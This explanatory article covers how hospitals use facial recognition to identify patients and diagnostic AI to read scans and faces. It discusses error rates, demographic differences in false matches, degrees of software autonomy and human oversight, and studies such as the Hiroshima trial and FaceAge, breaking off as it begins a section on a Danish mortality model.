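# Facial recognition and diagnostic AI in hospitals, and the pressure to replace physicians

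## What do these systems do, and when does software stop assisting a physician?

Hospitals now use both facial recognition and diagnostic AI on patients. Facial recognition software identifies a person from a picture of the face. Diagnostic AI detects, classifies or predicts disease from data such as a scan, a heart tracing, a set of laboratory results or a typed account of symptoms. It uses machine learning, which means that it learns patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Face analysis falls between the two, because it also works from a person's face but estimates illness, pain or age instead of identifying the person.

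Most of this software advises a physician, who then decides. Some of it already acts with no physician checking the individual case, and people in medicine and business disagree about how far that should go.

### Identity, face analysis and diagnosis

Facial recognition establishes identity in three steps, which the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a briefing for American legislators, calls detection, feature extraction and comparison. Detection finds a face in the image. Feature extraction turns the face into a template, a list of numbers describing it. Comparison scores how similar that template is to one already on file, and the system reports a match if the score is above a threshold.

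A hospital can run the comparison in two ways. Face verification (1:1) compares the face with one stored image to test whether a person is who she claims to be, as when a patient gives her name at reception and then looks into a camera. Face identification (1:N) compares the face with many stored images to find out who the person is. A hospital would need this for an unconscious patient who arrives without papers. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between images of the same person that it wrongly rejects. In a 1:N search, every stored face adds another chance of a false match, so the same software makes more false matches as the database grows.

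Face analysis examines a single image, whereas recognition compares two, and the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) explains that they use entirely different methods. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American agency that tests such software, evaluates them in separate programmes, as its *Face Technology Evaluations* explains. Ordinary usage is much looser. The Congressional Research Service found no agreed definition of facial recognition, and noted that vendors sometimes sell analysis tools under that name and that in medical diagnosis the phrase may have nothing to do with identity. The functions also overlap in practice. A system that verifies identity may estimate age, sex or mood as well, and someone could identify a patient from a photograph that a clinic took to look for a genetic syndrome.

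Most diagnostic AI analyzes scans, electronic health records or conversations rather than faces. Three kinds of model perform most of this analysis.

### From input to output

An image classifier starts from a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A neural network passes the grid through a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the layer before. Early layers respond to edges and patches of light and dark, and later ones combine these into larger patterns, such as a hazy area in a lung. The last layer gives a number, usually between 0 and 1, for each condition the developers chose. Developers train the network on many thousands of labelled images, using a procedure that adjusts its weights a little at a time to shrink the gap between its numbers and the labels. The network learns what pneumonia looks like from these examples, whereas engineers specified the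 relevant features by hand in the computer-aided detection that radiologists have used for about thirty years. A network trained this way can pick up patterns no physician looks for. Topol (2026), in *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, lists signs of type 2 diabetes and osteoporosis in chest X-rays, and of anaemia and kidney disease in electrocardiograms, though he adds that much of this still needs validation before it reaches practice.

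A risk score estimates the chance of a future event, such as a patient on a ward deteriorating in the next day. It uses entries in the patient's record, such as age, pulse, blood pressure and laboratory values. The simplest version, logistic regression, multiplies each entry by a weight, adds the results into a total $z$, and converts the total into a probability, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Developers fit the weights to data from past patients whose outcomes they know. Newer models replace the weighted sum with a more complex calculation but still produce a probability. A risk score is harder to check than a classifier because the outcome comes later and the score itself may change it. If an alert brings a physician to the bedside and she prevents the patient's collapse, the record shows a prediction that did not come true. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan,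 Boussina and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can therefore appear to get worse when the care around it is working.

A large language model (LLM) processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Training on large amounts of text sets those probabilities. A physician who types in a patient's age, symptoms and test results may get back a ranked list of possible diagnoses with a reason for each. The output is prose, with no fixed list of conditions and no threshold, so anyone measuring accuracy must first decide what counts as a right answer.

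The three categories overlap. Delphi-2M, which Topol describes, is built on GPT-2, an early language model, but its tokens are events in a person's medical history. It predicts which diseases the person will develop over the next twenty years, and when. Vision–language models draft reports from images. Developers also use LLMs to control other programs. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (2026) describes a system by Erdur and colleagues in which an LLM tracks a brain tumour's response to treatment by running off-the-shelf tools that prepare the scans, outline the tumour and measure its volume. The LLM had no special training for the job.

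### Why an accurate test can be wrong most of the time

A classifier or risk score produces a number, which becomes a test only when somebody chooses the threshold above which it counts as a warning. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Studies often summarize performance across all thresholds as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

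A patient flagged by the test would want to know how likely she is to be ill, which none of these figures measures. That probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it. Both depend on prevalence, how common the disease is among the people tested.

Take 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease, and a test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. Of the 100 people with the disease, the test finds 90 and misses 10. Of the 9,900 without it, the test wrongly flags 5%, which is 495. So 585 people get a warning and 90 of them are ill: a positive predictive value of 15.4%. Five warnings in six are false, from a test that most people would call accurate. In general,

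$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

The prevalence in the example is realistic. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that sorts chest X-rays, puts the share of images that show disease at 1% to 20%. The table shows results for the same test on 10,000 people at prevalences across that range, and then for a rarer disease.

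| Prevalence | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,800 | 200 | 400 | 81.8% | 97.4% |
| 5% | 450 | 50 | 475 | 48.6% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 1 | about 500 | 1.8% | 99.99% |

The software is identical in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, more than fifty people get a false alarm for each person whose disease the test finds.

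A figure like 99.9% in the last column does not prove safety, because at 1% prevalence a program that ignored the images and cleared everybody would have a negative predictive value of 99%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, found that high negative predictive values coexist with reduced sensitivity for subtle abnormalities. The table also keeps sensitivity and specificity constant when the patients change, but in real hospitals they may vary, since faint early disease is harder to detect than advanced disease.

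### From marking a finding to issuing the report

The consequences of those ten missed cases and 495 false alarms depend on how the hospital uses the output. Suppose a radiology department runs the test from the example on 10,000 chest X-rays.

In the most limited arrangement, the software draws a box around a suspicious shadow, and a radiologist reads the image and writes the report. She reads all 10,000 X-rays, so she can still find the ten cases the software misses. She also spends time dismissing the 495 false boxes.

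The department might then let the software reorder the worklist so that X-rays with a suspected emergency, such as a collapsed lung, come up first. The radiologist still reads every X-ray, but the software's errors can now affect patients before she looks at anything, because a patient whose collapsed lung it misses goes to the back of the queue. Only the radiologist, when she reaches that X-ray, or a ward doctor who calls for the result can correct the error. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a review of such workflows, cites a simulation by Baltruschat and colleagues in which reordering cut the average wait for a report of a collapsed lung from 80.1 to 35.6 minutes. The longest waits could grow unless the department added a safeguard.

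The idea of using software as a second reader comes from breast screening, where many programmes have two radiologists judge each mammogram and settle disagreements by discussion or a third opinion. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review of thirteen publications, found three roles for software in this scheme: an independent second reader, a triage step that determines how many humans read the image, and a source of annotations only. Who can catch an error depends on the details of the design. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one design in which the software counts as the second reader only when it agrees with the first radiologist, and a second human reads the image when they disagree. If the department used this design for its X-rays, and the radiologist overlooked one of the ten cases that the software had missed, the two would agree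 and nobody else would look. In another design, two humans read first, and the software's only role is to send cases they have both cleared to an arbitrator. A miss by the software then leaves the patient no worse off than she would have been without it, but false alarms create extra work.

The largest change comes when software clears the scans it judges normal and no physician sees them. *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes this as case allocation, in which the radiologist receives only the scans flagged as abnormal. In the example, she now reads 585 X-rays instead of 10,000. These include all 495 false alarms, which she can correct, but the ten missed cases are among the 9,415 X-rays she never sees. A missed case might still come to light if the doctor who ordered the X-ray thinks the result does not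 fit the patient, a colleague audits a sample of cleared images, or the patient comes back sicker.

The department can reduce missed cases by lowering the threshold. If this raises sensitivity to 99% and drops specificity to 60%, the software misses one case instead of ten, but the radiologist has 4,059 X-rays to read. Developers can also add a third answer besides "normal" and "abnormal". *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a design for prostate scans in which uncertain images go to manual review and users can override the software and send a case to a radiologist. The third answer helps with images the software marks as uncertain, but not with those it misclassifies with high confidence.

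Finally, the software could issue every report. The ten patients with missed disease still get a normal report, but 495 healthy people now also get a report of disease that no radiologist has checked. The treating physician can doubt the report but may not have the time or training to reread the image. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* places this at the top of its automation scale, which runs from 0 to 4, because no radiologist validates the reports. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) describes broader automation, in which software checks image quality, makes the diagnosis, writes the report and books the follow-up. It states that no current system fully achieves this.

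An assistive system is software whose output a clinician considers before making a decision, and an autonomous system is software whose output takes effect without a clinician reviewing the case. By these definitions, the software stops assisting a physician when it begins to clear normal scans, but only for the 9,415 patients whose images it clears. It still assists with the other 585, so one product can be both assistive and autonomous in the same department at the same time.

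### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers also distinguish between a human in the loop, who approves each decision before it takes effect, and a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can intervene, but whose approval is not needed for each decision. The radiologist who reads every marked X-ray is in the loop, while the colleague who audits a sample of the cleared ones is on the loop.

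The same terms apply to a risk score. Poursoltan and colleagues describe four set-ups for a model that predicts deterioration. In silent deployment, the model runs in the background, and the hospital compares its predictions with what happens to patients without showing them to clinicians. With a human in the loop, a clinician reviews each alert before anyone orders a test or starts treatment. With a human on the loop, the alert itself starts a fixed protocol, and staff review flagged or sampled cases afterwards. In the automated set-up, the model triggers a predefined, low-risk action and refers only cases that meet set criteria to a person. They expect many uses to stay with a human in the loop, and do not treat the set-ups as stages that every hospital should move through.

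On-the-loop supervision is useful only while the action can still be undone. A reviewer who finds a wrongly cleared X-ray the same afternoon can call the patient back. If she finds it six months later, the discovery is mostly useful for evaluating the software. *Postdeployment Monitoring and Surveillance Methods, Guidelines, and Possibilities for AI in Radiology* (Venugopal, Khubchandani et al., 2026) describes the choice of human role as a trade-off between the work of checking and the software's autonomy and risk. It distinguishes five positions for the human, the last of which is out of the loop.

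The word "autonomous" has a wider meaning in American medical billing. The American Medical Association's (AMA's) *CPT Appendix S*, a guide to wording the codes physicians use to report their services, sorts software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous. Assistive software supplies relevant data without drawing a conclusion. Augmentative software produces a new measure, such as a risk score. Autonomous software produces its own interpretation, at one of three levels. At Level I, it only recommends, and nothing happens until a physician accepts or rejects the recommendation. At Level II, it starts treatment or further tests after giving a physician a reasonable chance to stop them. At Level III, it starts them by itself and continues unless a physician intervenes. The AMA revised the guide in May 2026, in part because physicians needed clearer guidance on when software output could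 stand without their own interpretation, according to its *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. The revision kept Level I, so a system can still be classed as autonomous for billing when a physician decides every case.

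## How do hospitals use face recognition to identify people, and how accurate is it?

Hospitals sometimes treat the wrong person. *A Facial Recognition Mobile App for Patient Safety and Biometric Identification* (Jeon, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2014 case in which a physician confused two patients' surnames on the telephone and a surgeon then performed heart surgery on the wrong one. Other mix-ups happen when someone calls out a name and the wrong person walks into the examination room. *A Clinical Trial Evaluating the Efficacy of Deep Learning-Based Facial Recognition* (Sadahide, Itoh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Japan's health ministry counted 144 medical accidents from mistaken identity between January 2019 and December 2021. Most involved inpatients, and they happened most often in hospital rooms.

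Staff normally ask for two identifiers, such as name and date of birth, which works only if the patient can answer. Inpatients also wear a wristband, but wristbands can come off. A 1993 survey of 712 American hospitals, which Sadahide and colleagues cite, found 67,289 wristband errors, a rate of 2.7%, and about half of these were missing bands. The rate may be quite different today. Nurses may also hesitate to scan a band at night for fear of waking the patient.

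A camera can photograph a sleeping patient and doesn't require a wristband or an answer, but face recognition only establishes who the patient is. Two of the three serious surgical errors that Jeon and colleagues give as reasons for their app were operations on the wrong side of the brain and on the wrong lung. The surgeons had the right patient both times, so a face match would not have prevented either error.

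### From a photograph to a match

The template that the software extracts from a detected face is a vector, a list of numbers that gives a direction in space. Developers train the network so that vectors from two photographs of the same person point in more similar directions than vectors from photographs of different people. The Japanese trial used an engine from the company Glory, which trained it on more than ten million images. The engine extracts about 2,000 features from each face.

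To compare two faces, the software measures the angle between their vectors $a$ and $b$. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$CS = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom line divides by the lengths of the vectors so that only direction counts. With vectors of just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) give 24/25, or 0.96, which is nearly the same direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and give 0. Glory's engine rescales the result so that it runs from 0 to 1:

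$$\text{score} = 0.5 \times CS + 0.5$$

Two unrelated faces therefore score about 0.5, not 0. The score is also not a probability, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

Raising the threshold for a match gives fewer false matches but more false non-matches. According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), operators usually decide how many false matches they can tolerate and set the threshold accordingly. On a ward, a false non-match means a nurse takes another photograph or checks the wristband instead, while a false match could lead to a patient getting somebody else's drugs. Sadahide and colleagues therefore require zero false matches, even if the system then rejects some correct matches and slows the work down.

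### The Hiroshima trial

The trial enrolled 100 eye surgery patients, with an average age of 68, at Hiroshima University Hospital. On the day of admission, one ophthalmologist photographed all of them with an iPad in a windowless examination room. Each patient first sat for a reference picture with eyes open, no mask and good light. The ophthalmologist then photographed each patient in 16 conditions, which were every combination of mask or no mask, sitting or lying on the back, eyes open or closed, and bright or dim light. Two more pictures showed the patient lying on the right and left side, as if asleep. The dim light was 3 to 4 lux, and the bright light was more than 500 lux.

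The software compared each picture with the reference picture of the same patient, and also with those of the other patients. Comparisons of different people averaged about 0.50 in every condition. Some of the averages for the correct patient were:

| Condition | Average score, no mask | Average score, mask |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting, eyes open, bright | 0.785 | 0.714 |
| Sitting, eyes closed, dim | 0.731 | 0.664 |
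| Lying on back, eyes open, bright | 0.710 | 0.659 |
| Lying on back, eyes closed, dim | 0.691 | 0.636 |
| Threshold for a match | 0.642 | 0.620 |

Lying down lowered the score more than closing the eyes or dimming the light. Sadahide and colleagues attribute this to gravity changing the shape of soft skin. The system detects masks automatically and applies a lower threshold to masked faces. If it had applied the unmasked threshold of 0.642 to everyone, the average masked patient lying in the dark with eyes closed would have failed.

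Without masks, the system accepted the correct patient in 798 of 800 comparisons (99.7%). In the three simulated sleeping positions, also without masks, it accepted 298 of 300. With masks, it accepted 727 of 800 (90.8%), though it accepted every masked patient who was sitting with their eyes open.

The figures for accepting the right patient are encouraging, but the trial provides much less evidence about how often the system would accept the wrong one. Sadahide and colleagues set each threshold at the highest score that any pair of different people reached in the trial, across 158,400 comparisons, which guaranteed a false match rate of zero. Finding out whether the rate stays near zero would require testing the same thresholds on new patients. Even if all the comparisons were independent, which they cannot be with only 100 people, new pairs of different people would exceed the old maximum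 about once in 79,000 comparisons.

The patients were also easy subjects. The trial excluded anyone under 20 and anyone who could not open or close their eyes on request, which ruled out infants and unconscious patients. It also did not test people with dementia. A camera would be most useful for these three groups. All the patients were Japanese, and the reference picture was never more than a day old. A single photographer took every picture, whereas nurses would take them on a ward. Two of the seven authors worked for Glory. The paper's conclusion that the trial proved the system's safety goes further than the design allows.

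### Children under anaesthetic

The Seoul study by Jeon and colleagues included some of the kinds of patients missing from the Hiroshima study. They built a phone app and used it on 62 children, with an average age of five, at Seoul National University Children's Hospital. Thirty were outpatients, and 32 were inpatients awaiting plastic surgery or in intensive care. The app compared distances between 27 facial landmarks instead of using cosine similarity. It gave extra weight to the eyes and nose and reported a match at 95% similarity.

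Staff identified each child in the usual way and then with the app, at an average of four or five places in the hospital. The app recognised all 30 outpatients and 31 of the 32 inpatients, including children under anaesthetic and children who had just had facial surgery. The one failure was a child with a compression bandage over the face. Overall, the app was right in 285 of 286 checks.

The study also reports an accuracy of 99.99%, but this figure deserves less weight because 8,613 of the 8,899 comparisons were between different children, so an app that rejected everybody would have scored 96.8%. The app made no false matches in those 8,613 comparisons, but this could still happen by chance if the actual false match rate were as high as about 1 in 2,900. Poor or uneven light could delay a check by up to five minutes, and the app was not linked to the hospital's records. At least one author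 is affiliated with Oezsoft, the company that made the recognition engine.

### Searching a whole database

A short calculation shows how fast false matches build up in a 1:N search. Suppose an unconscious woman arrives who has never been to the hospital before, and the software compares her with all $N$ faces on file. The search goes well only if every one of those comparisons correctly fails. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

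$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N$$

where FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison. With a rate of one in a million:

| Faces on file | Chance of at least one false match |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

The Seoul study could not rule out a false match rate of 1 in 2,900 comparisons. At that rate, a search of only 1,000 records would give at least one false match 29% of the time.

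The independence assumption does not hold for every product. NIST explains that many developers run $N$ separate comparisons and sort the results, but others adjust the scores to the database or search it through an index, and some of these products keep false alarms roughly constant as the database grows. A hospital therefore cannot predict a product's 1:N performance from its 1:1 results and needs to test 1:N searches separately.

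A hospital can also narrow the search. At reception, the software could search only the patients with appointments that day, perhaps a few hundred people. No such shortlist exists for the unconscious woman. Raising the match threshold reduces false matches but makes the software more likely to miss a patient who is on file. The software could instead work without a threshold and show staff the eight or so most similar faces. That helps if she is on file, but if she is not, it will still show eight faces, all of them wrong.

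### How good is the best software now?

The software itself has become very good. In *Face Recognition*, a June talk on NIST's tests, Grother (2026) stated that a search "will succeed 100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the leaders, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, and the image is of reasonable quality and has not been manipulated. Grother, who works at NIST, added a 2004 portrait of himself to portraits of 12 million other people. When he searched with later pictures of himself, including one in full profile, ten algorithms ranked the 2004 portrait first.

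NIST ranks 1:N software by how many people each algorithm misses when it gives three false alarms per thousand searches, according to Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1:N*. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that in 2023 the leading algorithm, from the French company Idemia, correctly matched 99.88% in a category with 12 million police photographs. The company's security business, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced top results in the latest round this August, but this is a vendor's description of its own ranking. Grother stresses that NIST's benchmarks are not a certification.

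A hospital may well buy an algorithm less accurate than the best one. More than 350 algorithms have gone through NIST's 1:1 test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that one ranked 112th on border photographs wrongly rejected 1.08% of genuine pairs with the false match rate set at one in a million. Old software is a bigger risk. When Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, but two from 2014 failed.

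He attributes the remaining errors to very poor images, long gaps between photographs, children and injuries, all of which are common in hospitals. In one test, an algorithm from early 2024 searched a database of 1.6 million border photographs for people whose stored picture was taken ten years earlier, when they were young teenagers. It missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males. Some other algorithms did much better, and accuracy was highest for people between 30 and 60. Identical twins can also be mistaken for each other, because the similarity score between their faces can exceed the threshold for a match. About 0.7% of Americans have an identical twin.

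### Whose faces the software confuses

NIST finds more false matches among women, people from Africa and East Asia, and the old and the very young, though some algorithms are exceptions. It tests this by comparing people of the same sex, age group and origin. When one algorithm's threshold was set to give about one false match in 33,000 comparisons, the actual rate was about 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. These errors occurred even though the pictures were well-lit frontal portraits. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between people's faces, which an algorithm distinguishes poorly if its training data included too few people from their group.

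A 1:N search multiplies these differences. In one test, an algorithm searched a NIST database of about 350,000 people for faces that were not in it. It wrongly matched 1 in 16 East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 Eastern European men. The database held about five and a half times as many East Asian women as Eastern European men, which explains part of this eightyfold gap. Adjusting for that leaves a roughly fifteenfold difference. NIST also gives a hypothetical example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where the false match rate per comparison is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men. Although women are the minority, a search for a woman who is not in the database returns a false match about 18% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a man.

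Many hospital patients are older people, so average accuracy across all ages may overstate how well the software would work in a hospital. NIST recommends setting the match threshold for the group with the most false positives, which leads to more false non-matches in the other groups.

False non-matches also vary between groups, but by much less, and they depend more on how the photo is taken. Too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin raises the rate. So does a camera that isn't adjusted for a very tall or very short person, because it photographs the face at an angle. A fixed camera at reception could cause the same problem for a patient in a wheelchair. Better lighting and an adjustable camera would prevent much of this, but the hospital can do little about false matches except raise the threshold or change the algorithm.

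### At the desk, in the treatment room and at the door

The same error rates have different consequences depending on what the hospital uses the camera for.

Face recognition errors are easiest to tolerate at check-in. Patients usually are who they say they are, so most errors are false non-matches, where the system fails to match a patient to their own picture. A receptionist can settle those by asking for a document. The age of the stored picture matters more here than it did in Hiroshima, since a patient may return after ten years. Sadahide and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few Japanese hospitals had introduced facial recognition for patients, and their own system was a pilot not connected to the health records.

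Radiotherapy needs a stricter check, because the patient comes back for many sessions and each one delivers a dose planned for one person. In 2017 Silverstein and Snyder published a system that checks patients' faces using Microsoft's Kinect, a sensor built for video games. They tested it in light from 60 to 285 lux, and it worked less well at the darker end. Hiroshima's results at 3 to 4 lux suggest that newer software works much better in dim light, although the ophthalmologist there shone a small lamp at the front of the face. Treatment can also change the face between sessions, through weight loss, swelling or surgery, and Sadahide and colleagues say they have yet to study this.

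Hospitals also use face recognition to control staff access to doors and drug supplies. NIST gives the example of dispensing drugs, where a 1:1 check compares the user's face with the stored photo of the person they claim to be. The system might do this a few hundred times a day, and the user is nearly always the right person. A false non-match is an inconvenience, but a false match lets somebody take drugs in a colleague's name. Pharmacists from groups with high false match rates are more exposed to this risk. Grother points out that pictures of staff are easy to find on social media and company websites, and an impostor could hold one up to the camera. Software for a drug cabinet therefore has to test whether the face is live.

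Identifying people on a watchlist is harder, because almost no visitors are on it. NIST gives an example for a casino that also applies to a hospital of the same size. Suppose the hospital has banned 500 people, 10,000 people visit each day, and the false match rate is one in a million for each comparison. Each visitor is compared with all 500 banned people, so the chance of a false alarm is 500 in a million, or 1 in 2,000, per visitor. That makes an average of five false alarms a day. If one banned person visits each week and the software recognizes them every time, security staff will get 35 false alarms for each true one.

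Ceiling cameras would probably do worse, since they catch faces at a distance and from above. Grother shows an example in which a face only 32 by 24 pixels gets a high similarity score when compared with a stranger's. The closest real case in the NIST material is Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that used facial recognition to watch its shops. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, found that the system had generated thousands of false matches and banned the company from using such surveillance for five years.

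Having a person check each alert helps less than one might hope. According to Grother, current software is far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, especially when those people are tired, untrained or in a hurry. People do better than the software with faces they know well, and with twins. A nurse who has looked after a patient for a week can therefore correct the software, but a guard comparing two photographs of a stranger often cannot, so the guard should ask for other evidence before stopping anyone.

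Neither hospital study shows that facial recognition reduces wrong-patient errors. Sadahide and colleagues measured how often the software matched photographs and did not use it to direct anyone's care. Jeon and colleagues ran the app after staff had identified the child, and did not compare mistakes with and without it. Accurate matching does not guarantee fewer mistakes, because staff may skip the check when they are busy. Also, if a clerk attaches the first photograph to the wrong record, the software will keep matching the patient to that record. To measure the effect, a hospital would have to compare wrong-patient errors on wards with and without the cameras. Such errors are rare, so it would need many wards or several years.

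## What can software tell about a patient's health from the face?

Hospital staff in eastern Denmark photograph some patients with smartphones, partly to identify them. According to New Atlas' *A photograph of your face could hide clues of an early death*, researchers used about 28,000 of these pictures to train a model that ranks patients by their risk of dying soon.

Physicians have always judged patients partly by how they look, and two kinds of face analysis software are now used in ordinary care. Geneticists use software that suggests which rare syndromes a patient may have, and carers use an app that helps them score pain in people who cannot describe it. Software that estimates biological age or the risk of death is still at the research stage.

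### Rare genetic syndromes

Many genetic disorders change the shape of the face. A specialist may recognize the more common ones on sight, but there are thousands of rare ones, and most physicians will never see a case of any given one. Face2Gene, FDNA's free app for clinicians, analyzes a photograph of the patient and returns a ranked list of possible syndromes.

Gurovich and colleagues (2019) described the method in *Identifying Facial Phenotypes of Genetic Disorders Using Deep Learning*. The software finds the face, cuts it into regions and passes each region through a neural network, which scores every syndrome in its training set. The software then ranks the syndromes by their combined scores across regions. The developers trained it on more than 17,000 images covering over 200 syndromes. In a test on 502 other images, the correct syndrome was among the top ten 91% of the time.

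That is a good result for a search tool, but a top-ten list is not a diagnosis. For a hundred patients, the software would make a thousand suggestions, and 909 of them would be wrong even if 91 of the lists included the right answer. The test also used only patients with syndromes the software could name. In a clinic, the software can produce a list even for a child who has a disorder outside the training set or no genetic disorder at all. The geneticist has to examine the child and confirm any suspicion with a genetic test.

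A group led by researchers in Bonn designed GestaltMatcher to handle disorders outside its training set. It compares faces by the angle between their vectors, as identity software does, but its developers trained it to place people with the same syndrome close together. In *GestaltMatcher Facilitates Rare Disease Matching Using Facial Phenotype Descriptors*, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) used photographs of 17,560 patients with 1,115 disorders. The software could match patients who shared a disorder even when that disorder was missing from its training data. Two physicians in different countries, each with one puzzling patient, could use it to discover that their patients have the same disorder.

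The ranking is probably most useful alongside DNA sequencing. Sequencing turns up many variants in any one person, and the laboratory has to work out which of them, if any, causes the illness. In a German study, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) sequenced 1,577 patients with suspected rare disorders and reached a genetic diagnosis in 32%. For the patients who also agreed to have GestaltMatcher analyze their photographs, the diagnosis still came from the DNA, but the laboratories could rank the variants more efficiently than with clinical features and molecular scores alone.

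Accuracy depends on whose faces were in the training data. Lumaka and colleagues (2017) tested Face2Gene on children with Down syndrome, one of the most recognizable genetic conditions. The software identified 80% of the Belgian children and about 37% of the Congolese children. After further training on African faces, it identified about 95% of the Congolese children. So the gap came mostly from the training data, and better data could close it. For a very rare syndrome, though, there may be no photographs of patients from some populations.

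### Biological age and survival in cancer

People can estimate some of a person's risk of death from a photograph without software. In *Predicting Mortality From Human Faces*, people who looked older to raters died sooner, even after the researchers adjusted for sex and actual age. The hazard ratio, which compares rates of death, was 1.36. The association remained after further adjustment for measured health and cognitive ability. The association between how healthy people looked and when they died was less robust.

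FaceAge estimates a person's biological age, in years, from a photograph of the face. Its developers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, trained it on 58,851 photographs of people they presumed to be healthy, according to the group's *AI Tool Uses Face Photos to Estimate Biological Age*. If a 60-year-old man gets a FaceAge of 67, the developers interpret the extra seven years as a sign that he is biologically older than 60. Some of that gap may be error, because no age estimator is exact even for healthy people, and a single photograph is not enough to tell how much.

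The team tested FaceAge on 6,196 cancer patients from two centres, using photographs that staff routinely took at the start of radiotherapy. On average, the patients looked about five years older than they were. Those with a higher FaceAge had worse survival after adjustment for age, sex and type of cancer, most clearly among people who looked older than 85. According to the Artificial Intelligence in Medicine (AIM) Program's *FaceAge* page, a gene analysis found that FaceAge, but not calendar age, was associated with molecular mechanisms of cell ageing. This association supports the biological interpretation but does not prove it.

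The developers also asked ten clinicians and researchers to predict short-term survival from photographs of 100 patients having palliative radiotherapy, which aims to relieve symptoms when a cure is no longer possible. Mass General Brigham describes their predictions as only slightly better than a coin flip, even with some clinical context, and says they improved significantly with FaceAge. In the published paper, physicians had an area under the curve of 0.74 without FaceAge and 0.80 with it, where 0.5 is chance, so they did better unaided than Mass General Brigham's description suggests. The improvement is real but moderate, and a test on 100 photographs cannot show that any patient got better care.

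A later study, in Mass General Brigham's *AI Tool that Estimates Biological Age from Face Photos*, used two photographs of each patient to calculate a Face Aging Rate:

$$\text{FAR} = \frac{\text{second FaceAge} - \text{first FaceAge}}{\text{years between the photographs}}$$

If a woman's photograph at age 60 gives a FaceAge of 64, and another taken two and a half years later gives 68, her FaceAge has risen by 4 years in 2.5, a rate of 1.6. A rate of 1 would mean that her FaceAge had risen as fast as her actual age. The median rate in the study was about 1.4, and patients with higher rates had lower survival.

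The rate is sensitive to small errors. If harsh light in the second photograph adds three years to the estimate, the woman's FaceAge becomes 71 and her rate rises from 1.6 to 2.8. If the photographs had been taken only six months apart, the same three-year error would have added 6 to the rate. This may partly explain why the link with survival was strongest when the photographs were taken at least two years apart.

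The study covered 2,279 patients who had at least two courses of radiotherapy at one Boston hospital between 2012 and 2023. All of them had lived long enough to return and needed more treatment, so the result may not apply to people whose first course was enough. According to Harvard Gazette's *predicting cancer outcomes with a selfie* (2026), which gives the number of patients as 2,276, the photographs showed the harm done by both the advancing cancer and its treatment. A physician therefore can't tell from a high rate whether the disease is getting worse or the therapy has been hard on the patient, and those might call for opposite decisions.

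The largest test so far included more than 24,500 cancer patients over 60. FaceAge was higher than calendar age in 65% of them, and patients whose FaceAge was at least ten years above their calendar age had significantly worse survival. About a third of the patients did not look older than their age even though they had cancer, so a young-looking face is not a reason to skip a test.

According to Rheumatology Republic's *Face age could predict cancer survival*, the Face Aging Rate paper proposes using photographs that cancer clinics already collect, with no additional testing. In *Facial Health Recognition AI*, Mak (2025) presents a newer "foundation" model, a general model that developers adapt to several tasks. His team used it to build one algorithm for age and another for survival. Mak, a radiation oncologist who co-led the FaceAge work, has patents pending on the technology. For now,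 FaceAge is a research tool. Its code and trained weights are public, and adults can submit a photograph through a research website, but Mass General Brigham said when it announced the tool that FaceAge needed further research before clinical use.

### The risk of dying within days

Heckenbach and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen described the Danish model in *Nature Communications* in late 2026. It is meant for faster decisions. Emergency departments already sort patients by urgency and calculate an Early Warning Score from breathing rate, pulse, blood pressure, blood oxygen and level of consciousness. The researchers wanted to know whether a face contains information that these measurements miss.

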